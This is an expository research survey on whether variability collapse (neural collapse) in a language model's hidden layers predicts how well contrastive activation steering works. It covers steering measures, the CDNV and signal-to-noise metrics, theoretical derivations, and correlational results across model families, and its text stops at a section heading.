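# Does neural collapse in a model's hidden layers predict when activation steering will work?

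## Neural collapse, activation steering and the question that joins them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. A researcher adds a fixed vector of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state to make its text more cautious or more flattering, for example. Steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in trained classifiers, the networks that sort inputs into classes. Late in training, such a network represents all examples of a class by nearly the same point and spreads the points of the different classes evenly apart. Researchers usually compute a steering vector from the average positions of two classes of examples, so the tightness and spacing of those classes might predict which behaviours will respond to steering.

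The unevenness was there from the start. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied one recipe to seven behaviours of Llama 2 Chat, a family of conversational models from Meta. On 50 test questions per behaviour they measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. These are their results for the version with 13 billion parameters:

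| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
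| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Steering changed corrigibility substantially in both directions but hardly changed sycophancy, which fell slightly when the sycophancy vector was added. In open-ended answers, which GPT-4 scored, all seven behaviours shifted as intended, so the weak result for sycophancy may be partly due to the multiple-choice format.

An average can also hide what happens to single inputs, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They ran the same recipe on 40 datasets, most of them from a large collection of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written, with 1,000 questions for each behaviour or persona. Their two main models were Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. On every dataset the effect varied widely from input to input. For some inputs, which Tan and colleagues call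 anti-steerable, the vector pushed the model towards the undesired answer. On several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Part of this spread was an artefact of the answer labels. On some datasets the vector worked better when the desired answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B, although the researchers had balanced the letters in the training examples. "Yes" and "No" produced a similar bias, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

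Whether steering failed depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Datasets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769 (a value of 1 would mean identical rankings), although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. When the researchers searched again for the best layer on the worst datasets, almost all of them kept the same one, so a poor choice of layer did not explain the failures. Tan and colleagues suggested that the datasets for the unsteerable behaviours might be too small or of poor quality, that the model might not represent these behaviours along a straight line, or that what people count as one behaviour might be several separate ones inside the model. The last two suggestions are about geometry and set the direction for much of the later research.

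The problem has persisted. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average but often produced the opposite of the desired effect, and none clearly beat the rest. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, still described the standard vector as fragile because it shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Switching techniques does not easily solve the problem, since *Steering off Course* (2025) covers three different steering methods and finds all of them brittle across models and tasks.

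### From activations to a steering vector

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each layer, it holds a vector, or list of numbers, called the activation or hidden state. In Llama 2 7B Chat the vector has 4,096 entries, so it can be pictured as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Each of the model's 32 layers takes this vector as input and adds something to it, and the running total that passes from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

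Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether activations contain information about a concept, such as whether a statement is true. They collect activations from labelled examples and train a linear classifier to predict the labels, which yields a direction in activation space and a threshold along it. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read the information from the activations, but the model may not use that direction when it generates text.

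A steering vector starts from the same kind of labelled examples, which form a contrast dataset. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for the preference for immediate reward. The question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher feeds it to the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activation at that letter, in Braun's case at layer 13. Everything except the answer is the same in both versions, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel whatever has nothing to do with the choice. Over a few hundred such pairs, the researcher computes the mean μ₊ of the positive activations and the mean μ₋ of the negative ones. The steering vector is the difference of the two:

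v = μ₊ − μ₋

At run time the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h ← h + αv

where the number α is the steering strength. With α = 1, an activation that sat exactly on the negative mean would land exactly on the positive mean. A negative α pushes the other way. Large values damage the text, as Panickssery and colleagues found, which limits how far one can make up for a weak vector by turning up the strength. Every input receives the same shift, wherever its own activation happens to lie.

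A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the failures. Braun found that, for most of 36 datasets, a vector from about 150 pairs had nearly the same direction as one from 500 pairs (a cosine similarity above 0.95).

### How researchers measure steerability

The common measure comes from Tan and colleagues. For each test question they take the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the undesired one:

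m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

They compute the average of m over the test questions at seven steering strengths, from α = −1.5 to α = 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the seven averages. The slope of that line is the dataset's steerability. A slope of 2, for example, means each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the desired answer over the undesired one by e², or about 7.4. A slope near zero means the vector has little effect on average, and a negative slope means it shifts the model toward the undesired answer.

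Tan and colleagues computed the same slope for individual questions to identify anti-steerable inputs. A dataset can have a solidly positive slope even when steering moves a large minority of its questions in the wrong direction, so a geometric measure that predicts the average may not predict the effect on a given input. The slope also covers only the choice between two answer tokens. Tan and colleagues accept this because earlier work found that multiple-choice results generally track behaviour in free text.

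### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named and described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 image classifiers, covering three standard architectures and seven standard datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this terminal phase, they measured the activations of the last layer before the output and found that four properties emerged together.

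Suppose there are K classes. The mean activation of class k is μₖ, the mean over all classes is μ, and the output weights and bias of class k are wₖ and bₖ. The differences μₖ − μ are the centred class means.

- Variability collapse (NC1): examples of one class shrink towards their class mean. The within-class covariance, which is the average of (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ over all examples, goes to zero.
- Simplex arrangement (NC2): the centred class means approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K−1).
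- Classifier alignment (NC3): the output weights wₖ become parallel to the centred class mean μₖ − μ, with the same scaling factor for every class.
- Nearest-mean rule (NC4): the class with the highest score wₖ·h + bₖ becomes the class whose mean μₖ lies closest to h.

The simplex in NC2 is regular, so it is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The angle between any two centred means is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. No arrangement of K vectors can have a larger angle between every pair, and the simplex fits into K−1 dimensions, as *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) sets out.

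A contrast dataset for steering has two classes of equal size, so the formula gives a cosine of −1. This is true of any two such classes, because their means always lie on opposite sides of the midpoint, at equal distances from it. The simplex arrangement therefore carries no information about a single steering vector. Behaviours can differ in how tightly the examples cluster around their class means and in how the line between the means relates to the model's output.

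Neural collapse is also a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that the features of collapse appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen gradually, so a layer can be partly collapsed. How far a language model's layers collapse is an open question, because next-token prediction breaks all the usual conditions for collapse, as Wu and Papyan point out in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024).

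### A working measure of variability collapse

To compare layers or behaviours one needs a single number for NC1. The raw covariance will not do, because it shrinks whenever all activations shrink. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced the class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ it is

CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

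where σ₁² and σ₂² are the average squared distances of the examples from their own class means. The value falls towards zero as the classes tighten or move apart. If both variances are 1 and the means lie 10 apart, CDNV is 0.01; if the means lie 1 apart, it is 1. It is cheap to compute, which *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) gives as the reason for preferring it to the original measure, and Wu and Papyan use a modified version of it for language models.

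Research on steering separately arrived at nearly the same quantity. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) use a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the sum of the two class variances. Since the steering vector is the difference of the two means, this ratio equals 1/(2 × CDNV). A higher ratio therefore means a lower CDNV, and any result about one can be restated in terms of the other.

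CDNV has two limits. First, as *CÆNL* (2026) notes, a ratio of this kind cannot verify the other three properties of neural collapse (the simplex angles, the classifier alignment and the nearest-mean rule). Second, it counts variance in every dimension, including those that have nothing to do with the concept. For example, if two classes in 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 0.01 in each dimension and means that are 2 apart, the total variance of each class is about 41 and CDNV is about 10, which looks like no collapse. Yet the standard deviation along the line between the means is only 0.1, so a linear probe would separate the classes almost without error. Neural collapse requires much more than separability, so a behaviour could be easy to read from the activations in a layer that is nowhere near collapse.

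### Why collapse might bear on steering

Neural collapse and activation steering both rely on class means. The steering vector is the difference between two class means, and its length appears in the denominator of CDNV. If the examples of a behaviour sit close to their means, this difference describes nearly all of them, but if they are scattered, it may describe few. Panickssery and colleagues checked for this visually in 2023. They projected the activations of a contrast dataset onto two dimensions and looked for separate clusters of matching and non-matching answers, as a sign that the dataset would give an effective vector.

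A language model is a kind of classifier, because it is trained to pick the next token from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes theoretical work that extends the geometry of collapse to language models on this basis. But the classes in that theory are tokens, while honesty is a concept, and nobody trained the model to sort its inputs into honest and dishonest ones at layer 13. If classes like these tend to form tight groups, that would have to be a by-product of training.

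Three views of what decides steerability compete in the literature:

- On the separation view, steering works when the positive and negative examples form tight groups far apart, and Bhattarai and Alhanai support it with correlations across several model families.
- On the output view, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) presents it, steering works when the vector, passed through the unembedding, gives a high score to the target token.
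- On the shape view, many concepts lie along curves or surfaces, and a straight push can carry the activation off them, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) illustrates with the days of the week.

### Categorical and diffuse concepts

How much collapse could explain depends on the kind of concept. A concept is categorical when inputs fall into a few clear classes. A sentence is in French or in German, and there is little in between. Language models seem to give such concepts a simple geometry: *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises earlier findings that a pair of opposites such as male and female corresponds to a direction, and a category with several members typically to a simplex with the members at its corners. (A simplex in this looser sense need not have equal sides.)

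A concept is diffuse when it comes in degrees or in several forms. Size and sentiment come in degrees, and Braun describes how moving along a single direction can scale them up or down, whereas for languages or animals, which have no natural order, it is less clear what moving further would mean. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists examples from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where temperatures lie on a line, days of the week on a circle and colours on a curved surface. The days are hard to assign to just one of the two kinds of concept. They form seven clear classes, but the circle puts Monday closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, while the simplex of neural collapse would put every pair at the same distance.

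Honesty and caution are diffuse in both degree and form. For example, an answer can be more or less cautious, and it can be cautious by hedging or by refusing. A model might represent hedging and refusing along one direction or along two unrelated ones.

A contrast dataset hides all of this because its author has to put every example into one of two classes. Braun's illustration of an honesty item asks whether the sky is often blue, and counts "Yes" as honest and "No" as dishonest. One can compute a CDNV for a thousand such questions as easily as for French and German sentences, and it may well be low. A low value would mean that the model separates these particular answers, but it would not show whether an evasive answer or an admission of ignorance lies anywhere on the line between them.

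## Why perfect collapse would make steering work

In a perfectly collapsed layer, a steering vector would move every example of one class exactly onto another class, and a researcher could calculate its effect on the output in advance. The calculation is simplest in the last layer before the output, where Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse, because only one linear map separates that layer from the output scores.

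### The calculation

With K classes, let mₖ = μₖ − μ be the centred mean of class k. Under exact collapse, every example of class k sits at μ + mₖ, all the mₖ have the same length r, and the dot product of any two of them is −r²/(K−1). The output weights of class k are γmₖ, where γ > 0 is the same for all classes. The nearest-mean rule then implies that the constant part of the score is equal for all classes, so it cancels when their scores are compared.

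The logit of class k for an activation h is therefore γmₖ·(h − μ). For an example of the source class s, the logit is γr² for s and −γr²/(K−1) for every other class.

Now add α(μₜ − μₛ), the steering vector from the source to a target class t, multiplied by the steering strength. The logit of class k changes by

αγmₖ·(mₜ − mₛ)

The dot product for the target class is r² + r²/(K−1), so the target logit rises by αγr²K/(K−1). The source logit falls by the same amount. The two terms cancel for every other class, so those logits don't change.

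With K = 4, r = 1 and γ = 3, each unit of steering strength adds 4 to the target logit and takes 4 from the source logit:

| Steering strength α | Source logit | Target logit | Each other logit | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 44% |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 95% |

The source and target logits are equal at α = 0.5 and have swapped values at α = 1. The target logit minus the source logit is 8α − 4, so steerability, the slope that Tan and colleagues measure, is 8. In general the slope is γ‖v‖², where v is the steering vector. All class means in a simplex are the same distance apart, so ‖v‖ is the same for every pair of classes. Perfect collapse would therefore make every behaviour equally steerable and leave no anti-steerable inputs, which is far from what researchers find.

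However, the vector is made for one source class. If the input belongs to a third class, that class's logit stays at 3 while the target logit rises from −1, so the two are equal at α = 1 and the target logit is higher only when α is greater than 1.

### What each property contributes

Under perfect collapse, steering would work mainly because of variability collapse. At α = 1 the steered activation is exactly μₜ, which the network produces for target examples, so the output must be that of a target example. This is true even if the class means don't form a simplex and the weights aren't aligned with them. It would also be true in a middle layer if the later layers depended only on the steered activation, but in a transformer they also depend on the activations of other tokens through attention.

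Classifier alignment means that no other vector of the same length would raise the target logit relative to the source logit more than the steering vector v does. The difference between the two logits depends on the activation only through its component along wₜ − wₛ, and alignment makes v parallel to that direction. If v were at 60 degrees to wₜ − wₛ instead, it would raise the difference only half as much. However, Wu and Papyan found that direct alignment does not appear to develop with scale in language models.

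The simplex arrangement prevents steering from changing the logits of classes other than the source and target. Suppose the four centred means formed a square in a plane instead of a tetrahedron, again with r = 1 and γ = 3. An example at one corner would start with a logit of 3 for its own class, 0 for the two neighbouring corners and −3 for the opposite one. Steering it to a neighbouring corner with α = 1 would still bring the target to 3 and the source to 0, but it would also raise the opposite corner from −3 to 0 and lower the remaining one from 0 to −3.

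The nearest-mean rule puts the tie halfway between the two class means. If a constant 2 were added to the source class's score, the tie in the worked example would move from α = 0.5 to α = 0.75. A researcher who knew only the class means could not predict this shift.

### When the classes have some width

Real classes do not shrink to points. To see what their width does, take two classes and consider only the spread along the line through their means. Braun measures separation on this line with the discriminability index

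d′ = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where σ₊² and σ₋² are here the variances along the line only. Unlike CDNV, d′ ignores spread in all other directions. The earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, which had a CDNV of about 10 and so looked uncollapsed, has a d′ of 20.

Assume that both classes are Gaussian with the same standard deviation along the line and that the classifier draws its boundary at the midpoint. A source example then starts d′/2 standard deviations on the wrong side of the boundary on average, and steering moves it αd′ standard deviations towards the target. The share of source examples on the target side after steering is

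Φ(d′(α − ½))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At α = 1 this is Φ(d′/2).

| d′ | On target side before steering | On target side at α = 1 | Strength needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 0.9 |

Poorly separated classes thus need stronger steering, and strong steering damages the generated text. This is the simplest theoretical reason to expect class separation to predict steering success.

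But the same calculation also limits what class width can explain. Steering moves every example by the same vector, and a linear output layer turns that vector into the same change in logits wherever the example started. Class width therefore affects how many answers flip but not the slope γ‖v‖². Width alone also cannot produce anti-steerable inputs. Those must come from something the calculation leaves out, such as the layers between the steered one and the output, which may respond differently to the same shift depending on the input.

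### The average angle between class means

The two balanced classes of an ordinary contrast dataset form a simplex automatically, so finding one is not evidence of neural collapse. Part of this problem remains with more classes. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that when K centred class means have equal length r, centring alone fixes the average cosine between them. The centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. Expanding that square gives K terms of r² and K(K−1) dot products between different means, so the dot products must average −r²/(K−1). The average cosine is therefore −1/(K−1), the value neural collapse predicts, whether or not the model has learned anything.

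The square from the previous example has the same average cosine as a tetrahedron. Its neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0 and its opposite corners a cosine of −1, which gives an average of −1/3 over the six pairs. Distinguishing the two shapes therefore requires checking how much the cosines vary from pair to pair. Abrahao withdraws simplex claims from an earlier version of the same work for this reason and suspects that similar readings elsewhere have the same flaw.

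### The unconstrained features model

The calculation above assumes collapse. Theorists usually explain why collapse arises by simplifying the network to its last layer. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) proposed the unconstrained features model, in which training optimizes each example's activation directly, together with the output weights, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector.

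Collapse follows fairly easily from this setting. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that, with the usual cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, every best solution is a simplex arrangement and training cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. According to *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021), an idealised form of gradient descent finds collapsed solutions even without the penalty.

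Language adds a complication because the same context can have many possible next tokens. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) gave each distinct context a list of next-token probabilities and an activation that could take any value. They found that contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge to the same direction, even when the probabilities within the set differ. Information about those probabilities remains in a separate subspace. A four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories, using a vocabulary of only 104 tokens, had nearly the predicted geometry.

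Groups for broader concepts might form as a by-product of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Nobody labelled the subjects as animals or plants, but animals share many attributes that plants lack. As a result, the strongest pattern in which words follow which contexts separated animals from plants, and the trained model's activations clustered the same way.

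### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use the unconstrained features model to analyse steering itself. They divide the vocabulary into concepts, which are sets of tokens of equal size with no overlap. Each context contains tokens from one concept only, though the next token may come from any. Two assumptions complete the setup:

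- The probability of a next token z depends only on whether z belongs to the same concept as the context. It is a_z if so and b_z if not, with a_z greater than b_z.
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means, computed from equal numbers of positive and negative contexts. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under the two assumptions, M(z) is positive for all tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

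A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show what follows. Suppose that after a gloomy context the probabilities are 5% each for "happy" and "joyful" and 45% each for "sad" and "gloomy". After a cheerful context they are 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%. Steering the gloomy context towards cheerfulness gives:

| Steering strength α | "happy" | "joyful" | "sad" and "gloomy" together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
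| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| 3 | 11% | 89% | 0.3% |

At α = 1 the model predicts exactly what it would predict after a cheerful context, just as the earlier calculation gave the target mean. Above α = 1, "joyful" gains probability at the expense of "happy", although both belong to the target concept. A token gains probability only while its M(z) exceeds the average of M over the model's current predictions. Steering steadily raises that average, so the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest M(z) keep gaining probability, and those with the lowest keep losing it.

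Tokens outside the target concept have lower values of M(z) than target tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to prove that the outside tokens peak in probability at a smaller steering strength than any target token. There is therefore a useful range of strengths where target tokens are still becoming more likely, other tokens are becoming less likely, and the model has not yet narrowed its choice to a few words. This range varies with context, so no single strength will suit every prompt equally well.

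The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve. In the example it goes from 10% to 60%, 96% and 99.7%. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of M(z) loses all its probability at extreme strengths in either direction. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this in words as a return to the unsteered value, but their formula gives zero.)

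Steering also has a cost. Near α = 0, the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rises by approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M(z) over the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum. Halving a small steering strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. The formula also implies that steerability has a price, since the differences in M(z) that let the vector shift the output are the ones that increase the variance.

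### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. Google's Gemma 3 12B generated 500 positive texts for each concept. The negative texts either expressed the opposite concept or were whatever the steered model produced from an empty prompt.

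The rise and fall of token probabilities appeared across models and concepts. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model. It levelled off at large strengths, which the simple model does not predict. Real transformers rescale their activations before the output, so a very large steering vector outweighs the prompt, and the model makes the same predictions whatever the input.

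The S-shaped curve held less consistently. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and used Gemma to judge whether the concept was present, counting even a single related word. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Curves were less clean for lying than for joy, and worse when they steered early layers. Some curves dipped because punctuation became the most likely next token. Measurement error caused another irregularity. When they steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the judge at first counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the false early rise.

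An S-shaped curve would be weak evidence for collapse. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the same shape from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. If each unit of steering strength adds a constant to a concept's log-odds, the concept's probability must follow a sigmoid, no matter how widely the examples scatter.

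### How the assumptions build collapse in

The theory cannot show whether steering needs tight classes, because it already assumes variability collapse in everything that affects the output. It assumes that all contexts of one concept have the same next-token probabilities and that the model has learned these perfectly. Logits equal log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the logits of two such contexts can differ only by the same amount for every token, which does not change the probabilities.

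In this model, perfect collapse is sufficient for steering to work but not necessary. The rule that steering multiplies each probability by exp(αM(z)) needs only perfect training and the linear output layer. For their main theorems, Taimeskhanov and colleagues need M(z) to be positive for target tokens and not for others. They point out that this remains true if the probabilities of target tokens vary between contexts, as long as they stay above a fixed baseline. The vector has to favour the right tokens, a condition closer to the output view than to the separation view.

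It is often unclear which tokens are the right ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that "abstract concepts rarely map to well-defined token subsets" and that real contexts can mix several concepts. In their own results, the most likely tokens under very strong steering towards mathematics included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean", while steering towards lying produced "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". A lie usually consists of ordinary words, and the facts determine which of them make it a lie.

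Abrahao shows why this dependence on context rules out full collapse. One of the theorems in that work starts from an assumption much like that of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, namely that the choice between tokens of one category does not vary with context, and Abrahao calls it "quantitatively false in trained models". For a category of two tokens, Abrahao proves a lower limit on the spread D of the activations within the category:

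D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²

Here q is the average probability of one of the two tokens, I is the information that the context gives about which one comes next, and R is an upper bound on the distance between their output weights. If the two tokens are equally likely on average and the context fully determines which one comes next, the spread must be at least 2.8/R². The spread can be zero only if the context has no influence on which one comes next.

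Complete collapse would be undesirable for steering. If every honest answer had the same activation, steering with α = 1 would give the same next-token prediction for a question about the sky as for one about taxes. In a useful layer, activations within each class would vary little along the steering vector but still vary with the answer's content in other directions. This requires a high d′ but does not require a low CDNV.

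## The evidence that class separation predicts steerability

Steerability is the average gain in the logit difference per unit of steering strength. In the idealised last layer of a classifier, tighter classes let a steering vector flip more answers but do not change steerability. In real language models, however, better class separation correlates with higher steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai found this across six models and 38 datasets, and Braun found it for one older model on 36 datasets. These correlations don't show whether separation causes higher steerability.

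### Four measures of separation

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested two models each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of the 38 multiple-choice datasets, 26 cover personas and attitudes such as agreeableness or risk aversion, five contain true and false statements ranging from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, and seven pair a safe answer with an unsafe one on topics such as privacy and physical health. The researchers computed the steering vector and the separation measures on one half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. They treated each combination of a dataset and a layer as one observation.

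Let Δᵢ be the positive activation minus the negative activation for question i, so that the steering vector v is the average of the Δᵢ. Let V₊ and V₋ be the total variances of the two classes, summed over all dimensions. The four measures are:

- **Signal-to-noise ratio:** ‖v‖² / (V₊ + V₋). It is high when the class means lie far apart relative to the spread around them.
- **Mean alignment:** (1/n) Σ v·Δᵢ / (‖v‖‖Δᵢ‖), the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way.
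- **Manifold capacity:** 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which the two classes usually remain linearly separable after a random projection.
- **Intrinsic dimension:** the number of independent directions in which the Δᵢ vary. The estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ.

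These are the linear correlations with steerability:

| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

With all models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio has a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so a straight line accounts for 58% of the variance. The correlation is still 0.74 after controlling for layer, which amounts to subtracting each layer's average from both quantities. This compares datasets at the same depth, which is what matters for predicting which behaviours will respond to steering. It also shows that the overall result does not come merely from some layers being both better separated and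 easier to steer.

The ratio also predicts steerability within each group of datasets. Across models, its correlation with steerability ranges from 0.58 to 0.81 for personas, from 0.69 to 0.86 for truthfulness, and from 0.77 to 0.90 for safety. Intrinsic dimension is much less dependable, since its correlation is negative for personas and mostly positive for the other two groups.

The confidence intervals around these numbers are probably too narrow. Neighbouring layers of one model have similar activations, so the observations are not independent, and the evidence about differences between behaviours comes from only 38 datasets.

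### Variability collapse under another name

The signal-to-noise ratio equals 1/(2 × CDNV), so ranking datasets by one reverses their ranking by the other. Bhattarai and Alhanai report rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.79 for the ratio, depending on the model, so the correlations for CDNV are −0.62 to −0.79.

Galanti and colleagues define neural collapse as the average CDNV falling to zero, which they regard as essentially the variability collapse that Papyan and colleagues observed. Bhattarai and Alhanai mention neural collapse only as background, but their best predictor measures its first property, variability collapse. Their result supports the separation view in that behaviours with lower CDNV tend to steer better than those with higher CDNV, but the correlation does not show how close any behaviour is to collapse.

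Part of the correlation may have little to do with tight classes. Steering strength multiplies the vector at its full length, so a longer vector pushes further at the same strength. In the idealised last layer, steerability was proportional to ‖v‖², which is the numerator of the ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked the numerator and the denominator separately on the persona datasets:

| Model | Squared length ‖v‖² | Total variance V₊ + V₋ | Ratio of the two |
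|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | −0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, length alone predicts steerability fairly well. In the Llama models, length has almost no linear relation to steerability until it is divided by the variance. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, which makes raw lengths at different depths hard to compare. Dividing by the variance may help mainly by removing that difference in scale. Steering with vectors of equal length would show how much the tightness of the classes adds to the prediction.

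One contrary result probably reflects the same problem with raw distance. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including pirates, personality traits and public figures. The separation between positive and negative examples correlated at −0.045 with steering success, indistinguishable from zero. However, they did not divide the separation by the spread within the classes, and in the table above, raw distance also fails to predict steering success for this model. They also describe the separation inconsistently, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the example texts show the trait.

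Bas and Novak also measured success differently. A judge model scored how strongly the steered free text showed each trait, and they used that score without subtracting the unsteered model's score. A trait that the model shows anyway can score well even if the vector has no effect. Their result therefore counts against raw distance as a predictor, but not against CDNV.

### An artificial test with a known direction

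To explain the correlation, Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that poorly separated classes yield a steering vector that points away from the model's true direction for the behaviour. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they generated artificial activations of the form

x = a·u₀ + β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + …

where u₀ is the direction of the behaviour and the other uᵢ are unrelated features. Only 20 to 120 of the unrelated features are active in any one example. The coefficient a has a slightly higher average in positive examples than in negative ones, by a gap g of between 0.2 and 1.8. In most runs there are many more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this crowded arrangement superposition.

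They ran 6,000 simulations with 400 pairs each and computed π, the cosine between the steering vector and u₀. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with π. Its correlation with the number of active features was only −0.33, and it had no correlation with the maximum overlap between features. When they compared only simulations with the same features and the same number active, the median correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and π was 0.92.

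Most of this follows from the way they built the data. The unrelated features have the same distribution in both classes, so with unlimited pairs they would average out and the steering vector would point exactly along u₀. It misses u₀ only because 400 pairs leave some sampling error. The average squared length of that error is (V₊ + V₋)/n for n pairs, which gives approximately

π ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n·S))

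where S = g²/(V₊ + V₋) is the signal-to-noise ratio without sampling error. With 400 pairs, an S of 0.0025 gives a π of about 0.71, and an S of 0.025 gives about 0.95. Any measure that rises with S must therefore rise with π, and collecting more pairs would improve π just as well.

Sampling error is probably not the main problem in real datasets, because Braun found that the direction of most vectors hardly changes after about 150 pairs. A real vector is more likely to miss its target because the positive and negative examples also differ consistently in something else, such as tone. Adding more pairs would not average out that difference, and the artificial data do not include one. The experiment shows that scatter can spoil a steering vector, but not that it explains why some behaviours are unsteerable.

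### How far the examples agree

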